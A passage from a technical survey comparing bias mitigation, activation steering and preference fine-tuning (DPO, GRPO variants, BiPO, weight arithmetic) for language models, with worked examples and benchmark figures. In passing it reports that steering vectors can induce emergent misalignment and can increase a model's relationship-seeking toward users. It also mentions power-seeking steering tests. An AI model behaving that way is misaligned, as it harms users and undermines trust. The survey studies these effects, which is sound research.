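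If bias is measured by $w\cdot g$, the method always reduces it to zero, because $g$ has length 1 and so $w'\cdot g=w\cdot g-w\cdot g=0$ for every word. This would be true even if $g$ were a random direction, so a score of zero shows only that the subtraction worked. A useful test has to measure something the method doesn't remove by definition, such as the distances between words.

Gupta and colleagues' main result has a milder version of this problem, because they swapped gendered words in the training data and then counted gendered words in the output. Other tests showed no improvement. When they used the models' activations to predict people's occupations from their biographies, the rate of correct predictions differed between men and women by an average of 10.2 percentage points with their best small model and 10.0 with the one trained without swapping. The model trained with swapping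 also did worse on three tests of stereotyped associations in the activations, such as men with careers and women with family.

### Steering away from stereotypes

Steering applies a similar idea to the activations of a language model. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social bias. In one question, the police stop a speeding car carrying David Li and Timothy Schneider, and the model has to say who was driving. Nothing in the text settles this, so the right answer is "Can't answer". Mistral 7B Instruct chose David Li, but with steering it chose "Can't answer".

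They computed one vector for each of eight kinds of bias, such as age, race and religion, using 300 pairs for each. As in Panickssery and colleagues' method, the members of a pair differ only in the answer letter, and one letter stands for a less stereotypical answer. The vector is the direction that best fits the differences in activations. They tuned its strength on other BBQ questions and tested it on four benchmarks:

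| Benchmark | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, average of 8 kinds of bias | 52.1 | 65.0 |
| CLEAR-Bias, average of 6 | 68.5 | 76.8 |
| StereoSet combined score, average of 3 | 70.6 | 71.6 |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 50.7 | 46.8 |

Like BBQ, CLEAR-Bias consists of questions, but it adds wording meant to provoke a biased answer. The vectors worked on these questions too, but helped much less on StereoSet, which compares the probabilities of sentences. The religion vector improved the scores on BBQ and CLEAR-Bias but lowered the StereoSet score from 87.6 to 83.5.

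Part of the gain on BBQ could come from the model choosing "Can't answer" more often in general. That would raise its score on the ambiguous half of the questions, whatever it associates with each group, and lower it on the other half, where the text identifies the person. Separate scores for the two halves would help show whether this happened.

### Scaling the correction

A fixed steering vector shifts every input by the same amount, even though some inputs need a larger correction than others or a correction in the opposite direction. Suppose two sentences have gender components of 2 and −0.5, where zero is neutral. Subtracting 1 from both gives 1 and −1.5, which moves the second further from neutral.

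Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, instead subtract each input's own component, which brings both components to zero. They build their vector from a model's answers about which gender each sentence describes, not from minimal pairs. They group the sentences by answer and average the activations in each group, giving more weight to sentences with a clearer answer.

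This greatly reduced the difference between the probabilities of female and male answers on new sentences of the same kind in some models. The typical difference fell from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, but only from 0.65 to 0.32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The correction was less reliable on a new task, in which Qwen-1.8B filled in a pronoun in sentences about people such as surgeons. Most activations had a female component along the vector, even when the model favoured "he". The method therefore didn't correct the male bias enough, and making the correction stronger didn't help. It worked better after Cyberey and colleagues subtracted the average activation of a third of the new sentences, which moved the neutral point to suit the task. Scaling the correction therefore requires knowing the neutral point, which can differ between tasks.

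After a similar adjustment, the method also narrowed most of the largest gaps between the jobs Qwen assigned to people with women's names and to people with men's names. So the vector had some effect on names, even though it came from sentences that described people in other ways.

Removing more directions can make a model less accurate. *No Training Wheels* (Gupta, Sethi and Sethi, 2025) tried to reduce the influence of age on a model that identifies gender in photographs. Removing a single direction raised accuracy for the group the model served worst from 74.3% to as much as 79.7%. Removing a separate direction at every layer lowered that group's accuracy to about 50%, probably because this also removed information the model needed.

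### Training on both versions of a prompt

The methods described so far change the training text or the activations. Chatbots also go through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and learns from the scores a reward model gives them. Demir and colleagues explain why this training doesn't lead to equal treatment, even if the training data contain both versions of every prompt.

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, and its training loss depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to every score for prompts that mention a man wouldn't change that loss, so those scores aren't on the same scale as scores for prompts that mention a woman.

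GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, also works within one prompt. It samples a group of answers, scores them, and converts each score $r_i$ into

$$\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation for the group. This cancels any bonus that every answer to a prompt receives, but it keeps any preference for one kind of answer over another. Suppose the reward model gives a warm answer 3 and a direct answer 1 when the prompt mentions a woman, and the reverse when it mentions a man. GRPO will then teach the model to be warm to women and direct to men.

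To see whether this happens in practice, Demir and colleagues scored identical answers under both versions of a prompt. On average, the same answer scored 0.24 higher under the white version than the Black one, and 0.24 higher under the male version than the female one. GRPO cancels these differences. But answers also scored higher under the version they were written for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. That bonus remains, so GRPO rewards the model for tailoring its answers to the group.

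They tested four ways to connect the two prompts. The first, Response Matching, trains the model to give similar next-token probabilities under both prompts. One model trained this way described a male change management executive's job in general terms but said a female one was responsible for gender inclusion.

Reward Symmetrization scores each answer under both prompts, swapping the answer's gendered or racial words before scoring it under the second, and uses the average as the reward. In the example above, warm and direct answers would both average 2, so tailoring its answers would not raise the model's reward. However, an answer that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other would still beat one that scores 5 under both.

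Reward Expectation Matching penalises the difference between the average scores under the two prompts. These scores may be on different scales, and the penalty can miss tailoring completely. For example, if women get warm answers and men get direct ones, both averages are 3 and the penalty is zero.

The last method, Transformed Reward Expectation Matching, avoids both problems by comparing the two sets of answers under the same prompt. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the two prompts, $y$ and $y'$ the answers to them, and $\tau$ the word swap. The penalty is

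$$\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb E[r(x,y)]-\mathbb E[r(x,\tau(y'))]\bigr)^2+\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb E[r(x',y')]-\mathbb E[r(x',\tau(y))]\bigr)^2$$

In the example, under the woman's prompt, the answers written for women score 3 and those written for men score 1. The gap is 2 under each prompt, so the total penalty is 4.

Demir and colleagues tested these methods on Qwen3-4B, which they had first fine-tuned on conversations that don't mention people. This starting model treated groups fairly evenly but wasn't very helpful. Ordinary GRPO made it more helpful, but its answers became less equal in substance, tone and assumed ability, and it made more unprompted comments about people's race or gender. All four methods reduced these effects with little loss of helpfulness. The last method got the best scores for open-ended answers, but none kept the model as even-handed as the starting model.

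The scores for open-ended answers are somewhat noisy. Three language models judged one answer at a time and had to estimate how it would differ for the other group. Their agreement was only modest after correcting for chance.

### Other languages, groups and tasks

Training in one language can reduce bias in others. In *Bias Beyond English*, Zhou and Lu (2025) trained the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa on swapped English text. Its bias score fell by 12.7% in English and by 4% to 6% in Chinese, Russian, Thai and Indonesian. Subtracting a bias direction computed from English text lowered the score more, by 22% in English and by 23% to 38% in the other languages. Zhou and Lu suggest that the languages have similar bias directions.

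A lower score doesn't always mean less bias, though. The score measures how far a model's probabilities differ between a stereotypical sentence and an altered one, so a model that can't tell the sentences apart also gets a low score. Zhou and Lu think this explains why Qwen 2.5, which doesn't properly support Thai, scored low in Thai. They used machine translations of American stereotypes, which may miss local ones.

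Bias can also rise in a language that wasn't part of the training. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, trained another multilingual model, mBERT, on swapped text in French, German or Dutch. The columns show its bias score in each language:

| Trained on swapped text in | English | French | German | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.1 | 11.1 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
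| French | 9.4 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 15.1 |
| German | 10.2 | 8.4 | 6.4 | 17.1 |
| Dutch | 7.7 | 9.1 | 6.0 | 14.7 |

English got worse each time, though it had the lowest score to begin with and so had the least room to improve.

There is less evidence about other groups. When Gupta and colleagues extended their method from gender to race, the improvement was smaller. Siddique and colleagues computed a separate vector for each kind of bias. Demir and colleagues trained and tested their methods only for Black and white people and for women and men, so it is unknown whether the methods would help other groups.

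Whether the effect carries over to other tasks seems to depend on what the training compared. Gupta and colleagues' training balanced the model's writing but not its activations, and Response Matching worked better on one-word answers than on long ones. Testing on a single benchmark can also miss a problem. After Demir and colleagues trained a model with ordinary GRPO, it looked less biased on BBQ, but its open-ended answers had become less equal.

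### Ignoring a word or losing the stereotype

Suppose a model assesses an application the same way whether the applicant is named Emily or Ryan, but always makes the engineer a man when asked for a story about an engineer. Swapping the names tests for gender bias in the assessment, but it can't detect the stereotype in the stories because the request for a story contains no name to swap.

When Gupta and colleagues predicted occupations from biographies, deleting words such as "he" and "she" reduced the gap between men and women to 6.6 percentage points, which their own training had failed to do. But deleting the words only makes gender harder to detect, and the rest of the biography may still reveal it. It doesn't change what the model associates with each gender. According to the review *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), Caliskan and colleagues similarly objected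 that debiasing word embeddings blinds a system instead of teaching it to act fairly.

For many decisions, ignoring the group is enough. An applicant mainly needs a fair assessment, whatever stories the model would write. But ignoring the group is a mistake when it matters to the answer, as it does for questions about some health risks or about resources that differ between the two groups.

Demir and colleagues therefore also trained models on a mixture of prompts and applied the penalty only where the answers should match. The models still used race and gender in open-ended answers where relevant. But the model trained with Transformed Reward Expectation Matching did worse than the one trained with ordinary GRPO on multiple-choice questions that called for treating groups differently, such as questions about legal distinctions. It was also no more even-handed than the ordinary GRPO model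 on yes-or-no decisions where the group shouldn't matter.

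## The same pairs used for steering and for fine-tuning

Most experiments on steering and on fine-tuning use different pairs, which makes failures hard to explain. If a vector for politeness also makes answers longer, the cause could be the pairs or the way the method uses them. Testing both methods on the same pairs would help show which. Preference data can serve both purposes. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) uses a prompt with its preferred answer as the positive text and the same prompt with a low-quality answer as the negative one.

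### Does DPO just add a vector?

*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPO is itself a form of steering because it approximately adds one fixed vector to the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the next token. The argument starts from the one-token case, where DPO pushes the hidden state along $W_c-W_r$, the difference between the output vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens.

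To test the claim, they trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on two preference datasets. For each of $N$ held-out prompts, they compared the final hidden state before and after training, and averaged the shifts:

$$v^*=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h_i^{\text{DPO}}-h_i^{\text{base}}\bigr)$$

The shifts for individual prompts mostly had a cosine between 0.92 and 0.96 with $v^*$. Squaring the cosine gives the share of a shift's squared length that lies along $v^*$, here 85% to 92%. The rest differs from prompt to prompt and must be spread over many directions, because no second direction was nearly as important as the first.

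When Raina and colleagues subtracted $v^*$ from the trained model's hidden states, they nearly restored its original behaviour. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if every shift is close to $v^*$, subtracting $v^*$ must bring the hidden states close to where they started. It does suggest that the rest of each shift has little effect on the behaviour they measured. In another test, they added $W_c-W_r$ to the original model's hidden states, which improved its alignment scores up to a moderate strength. They treat this vector as the same as $v^*$, though nothing in the derivation makes the two equal.

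*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) points out two limits of the derivation. First, it is exact only at the word where the two answers first diverge, such as "technically" and "supportive" in the two assessments of Emily. After that word, the answers' hidden states differ, so the gap between their log-probabilities no longer reduces to a single direction. Second, $W_c-W_r$ depends on the two words, so a pair that diverges at other words has a different direction, and using one direction for all pairs is a further approximation.

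This approximation can fail badly for the answer-letter pairs of Panickssery and colleagues. Training a model on these pairs with DPO, with the question as the prompt and the letters as the answers, would push the final hidden state along $W_A-W_B$ for half the pairs and the opposite way for the other half. No fixed vector added at that point could favour the right letter in both halves. A fixed vector does work at a middle layer, where the model has not yet turned its choice into a letter. Whether DPO resembles steering therefore depends on the pairs and on the layer.

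How closely fine-tuning and steering agree also depends on the behaviour. Jafari and colleagues trained small additions to a model's attention weights with DPO, then compared the resulting shifts with vectors from Contrastive Activation Addition for 150 concepts. The shifts and vectors agreed better for changes that affect a whole answer, such as its language or format, than for changes in how an argument develops. They note that a low cosine similarity between the two doesn't rule out another fixed direction that would fit the shift better.

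Raina and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that DPO teaches models to behave as if they held certain values but not to believe in them. The evidence doesn't establish this, because every change in what a model writes must pass through the final hidden state, whether it began as a shallow adjustment or a deep one. They did find that the changes were concentrated in one direction in the upper layers, but *Alignment is Localized* (2025) traces the effect of preference training in one model to a few middle layers. These findings are compatible, since a change in a middle layer carries through to later ones.

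### Learning a vector from a preference loss

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) had already connected steering and fine-tuning by showing that one step of gradient descent on a simplified preference loss is equivalent to steering, with the learning rate as the steering strength. The proof assumes that the step changes the activations directly, whereas ordinary training changes the weights.

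One can also train a vector this way on purpose. Bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), introduced in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024), leaves the model's weights alone and uses a preference loss to learn a steering vector $v$. Let $u_v(y)$ be $\beta$ times the change in the log-probability of answer $y$ when $v$ is added. Apart from a constant factor, the loss for a pair is

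$$-\log\sigma\bigl(u_v(y_c)-u_v(y_r)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(u_{-v}(y_r)-u_{-v}(y_c)\bigr)$$

The first term is the DPO loss, with a vector trained in place of new weights. The second term trains the vector so that subtracting it favours the rejected answer, which lets the same vector strengthen or weaken the behaviour.

An averaged vector records how the activations differ when the model processes the two answers. BiPO instead trains a vector to change the probabilities the model assigns to them. This can remove an off-target difference or make it worse. Suppose the average difference is (1, 0.5), where the first coordinate is the concept and the second is length. If moving along the length coordinate doesn't affect the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, the first training step moves $v$ along (1, 0). But if it affects the gap three times as much as moving along the concept coordinate,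 the step is along (1, 3). The cosine with the concept is then 0.32, compared with 0.89 for the average.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduced RePS, a related method that also trains in both directions but doesn't compare the model with a reference. *YaPO* (2026) objects that BiPO's vectors mix many features, and instead learns a vector from the features of a sparse autoencoder, which should make it easier to inspect. Training still favors a length feature if it lowers the loss, just as it would with any other vector.

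### Subtracting one fine-tuned model from another

Weights can be subtracted just as activations can. *Editing models with task arithmetic* subtracts a model's weights before fine-tuning on a task from its weights afterwards. Adding the difference to a model improves its performance on that task. One can also negate the difference or combine it with those from other tasks.

Contrastive weight steering uses two fine-tuned models, trained on opposite behaviours. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, do this for writing style and adjust how strongly the style appears. To see what the second model contributes, suppose fine-tuning changes the original weights $\theta_0$ by a part $s$ that both datasets teach, such as the format of the answers, and a part $d$ that has opposite signs in the two models:

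$$\theta_+=\theta_0+s+d,\qquad \theta_-=\theta_0+s-d,\qquad \theta_+-\theta_-=2d$$

The shared part cancels, as it does when one subtracts activations, but a systematic off-target difference remains. If the polite training answers are always longer than the rude ones, length is part of $d$.

A fine-tuned model can also be used to compute an ordinary steering vector. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) runs the same prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning on a narrow task and averages the differences in activations, much as Raina and colleagues did. Like the fine-tuning, these vectors induce emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour that spreads well beyond the topic of the fine-tuning data.

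### What each method can express

A steering vector changes an activation by the same amount whatever the input. A change in the weights has an effect that depends on the input. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write both as changes to a layer that turns an activation $h$ into $Wh+b$:

$$(W+m_1\,\Delta W)\,h+(b+m_2\,\Delta b)$$

Steering changes only $b$. Fine-tuning can change $W$ as well, so the shift it produces includes $\Delta W\,h$, which varies with $h$.

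*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper et al., 2026) uses "steering" more broadly, for any learned change to the activations. This includes multiplying them by a matrix, an operation whose effect also depends on the input. In the paper's analysis, a block of the model takes an input $x$, computes features $F(x)$, and outputs $x$ plus a weighted sum of those features. If the features stay fixed, fine-tuning can change their weights but not the $x$ term. Multiplying the block's output by a matrix changes both terms together. The paper proves that neither method alone can produce every combination of $x$ and $F(x)$, but the two together can produce almost any.

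Their simplest example uses a single number for $x$, and $F(x)$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. The table adds the fixed vector that pairs usually supply:

| Change | Output | At $x=-1$ | At $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $x+F(x)$ | −1 | 2 |
| Add a fixed vector | $x+F(x)+v$ | $-1+v$ | $2+v$ |
| Multiply the output | $\beta(x+F(x))$ | $-\beta$ | $2\beta$ |
| Fine-tune the weight on $F$ | $x+\alpha F(x)$ | −1 | $1+\alpha$ |
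| Multiply and fine-tune | $\gamma_1x+\gamma_2F(x)$ | $-\gamma_1$ | $\gamma_1+\gamma_2$ |

Suppose the desired outputs are −2 and 2. A fixed vector always leaves the outputs 3 apart, multiplication always makes the second −2 times the first, and fine-tuning can't change the first from −1. Only the last row can produce both outputs, with $\gamma_1=2$ and $\gamma_2=0$. But a fixed vector can produce 0 and 3, which neither multiplication nor fine-tuning can do alone.

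These limits are much looser in a whole model, where fine-tuning also changes the features and the earlier layers. On six reasoning tasks, Adila and colleagues trained small matrices that adjusted the activations at every layer, and average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning. When they trained a single vector per layer instead, average accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning. The largest gap was for Qwen3-4B on ListOps, a task about nested operations on lists, where vectors reached 65.3% and full fine-tuning reached 77.1%.

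Combining the two methods helped less than the theory might suggest. It gave the best or joint-best accuracy in five of nine combinations of model and task, but never by more than 0.6 points. All of these experiments used training tasks with correct answers, so they show how well a vector can work when it is optimized on a training loss, but not how much worse a vector averaged from pairs would do.

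### Comparing the methods in practice

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, tried to make models express emotions by prompting, steering, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO. These are some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. "Free text" is the share of open-ended answers that GPT-4o labelled with the intended emotion, and "self-report" is the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model named that emotion as its own. Fluency and coherence are on a five-point scale:

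| Method | Data | Free text | Self-report | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | EmoVignette | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vectors in all layers, weaker | EmoTranslate | 72.7% | 1.7% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Vectors in all layers, stronger | EmoTranslate | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| SFT | EmoTranslate | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Vectors in two layers | GoEmotions | 74.6% | 98.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
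| DPO | CARER | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

The fairest comparison is between the vectors and SFT on EmoTranslate, which contains everyday sentences, each in a neutral and an emotional version. With about the same effect on free text, SFT produced slightly better writing and did far better on self-report. Both methods used the same dataset, but SFT trained only on the emotional versions, while the vectors came from classifiers that separate emotional from neutral text.

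Vectors from GoEmotions had a self-report score of 98.6%, so the low scores don't reflect a general limit of steering. Some of the difference comes from which layers the vectors are added to. Another set of GoEmotions vectors, added in two middle layers, gave a self-report score of 98.6% and a fluency of 4.3. Adding vectors of the same kind in every layer gave a self-report score of 74.8% and a fluency of 1.6, although the steering strengths were not directly comparable.

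The DPO result is weak evidence of how well DPO works. The training data came from CARER, a collection of user-written texts labelled by emotion, and training ran for 128 steps, compared with 2,048 for SFT. A fair test would train DPO on the EmoTranslate pairs, with the emotional version as the chosen answer.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also found side effects that depended on the emotion. Steering towards joy made models less robust to false information, less careful about privacy and more biased in their preferences. Steering towards anger made them more toxic but less likely to leak information. Any method that makes a model express an emotion convincingly would probably have some of these effects, so a side effect is not necessarily a flaw in the method.

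Xu and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison. In one layer each of Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, they used both SFT and RePS to train a steering vector, a low-rank weight change and an unrestricted weight change. They also included a vector computed as a difference of averages. They tested the methods on psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark.

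For each question they had a pair of answers, $A_+$ with the concept and $A_-$ with its opposite. They measured preference for the concept and a quantity they call utility:

$$\text{preference}=\log\frac{P(A_+)}{P(A_-)},\qquad \text{utility}=\log\frac{P(A_+)+P(A_-)}{1-P(A_+)-P(A_-)}$$

Xu and colleagues then scaled each trained change up and down. For all three kinds of change, preference rose roughly in a straight line at first and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero and fell as the change grew in either direction. They suggest that large changes push activations outside the range the later layers learned to handle in training.

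Utility is an imperfect measure of quality because it depends on the probability of two particular texts. Suppose the two answers have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and a change to the model halves both probabilities by making it word equally good answers differently. Preference stays at 0.69, but utility falls from −3.48 to −4.18. The similar curves also don't show that the methods have the same side effects, since neither quantity measures other behaviour.

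The experiment does show that adjustable strength, a common reason for choosing steering vectors, isn't unique to them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, trained a vector that could increase or decrease Llama-3.1-70B's tendency to seek a relationship with its users. In a test with 297 people, this behaviour increased steadily with the vector's strength, and coherence did not fall significantly. Scaling a change in the model's weights might have worked too.

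There is less evidence about new tasks. Jafari and colleagues' weight changes worked on concepts absent from their training data and beat prompting on AxBench for all six models. Accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, changed by less than one point. However, the model receives a description of the concept with the instruction, so it can infer what a new concept requires. A fixed vector doesn't use a description, so the two methods are hard to compare.

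### Which failures follow the data

A systematic off-target difference between the two sides of the pairs, such as extra length, affects averaged vectors, preference training and weight subtraction alike. For example, Xenos and colleagues had to remove a topic direction when steering, and Huang and Goyal's model picked up emojis from DPO. But these experiments used different data, so they don't show which method is more affected by the same flaw.

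Wrong labels are also a problem in the data, but they probably affect steering and fine-tuning differently. If a random 10% of the pairs are the wrong way round, they cancel another 10%, so the average keeps its direction but shrinks to 80% of its length. A larger steering multiplier restores the length. A fine-tuned model has enough parameters to memorise the wrong pairs, which a single vector can't do. This reasoning rests on arithmetic, and none of the shared-data experiments covered here tests it.

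Steering and fine-tuning also lose quality at high strength, and Xu and colleagues compare this loss using the same pairs for both methods. Sensitivity to the choice of layer is mainly a problem for steering, because full fine-tuning can spread its changes over the whole model.

It's less clear why some inputs move the wrong way. A fixed vector can't adapt to each question, which may be why about a third of Braun's test questions moved against the intended direction. A fine-tuned model can adapt to each question, but it may not learn to. Finding out would require training on Braun's pairs and measuring the effect on each question, as he did for steering. Both methods would also have to be tuned by the same criterion. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) builds its SFT and DPO data from the same survey statements, but stops DPO according to the gap between chosen and rejected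 answers and picks the steering layer that changes behaviour most.

Likelihood displacement seems to come from the loss, whether training changes the weights or a steering vector. An averaged vector is computed without a loss, and SFT directly raises the probability of the chosen answer. BiPO, like DPO, rewards only a wider gap between the probabilities of the two answers, so its vector could make both less probable. Razin and colleagues traced displacement to changes in the hidden state, which is the only thing a steering vector changes directly. Comparing the chosen answers' probabilities with and without a BiPO vector would show whether this happens.
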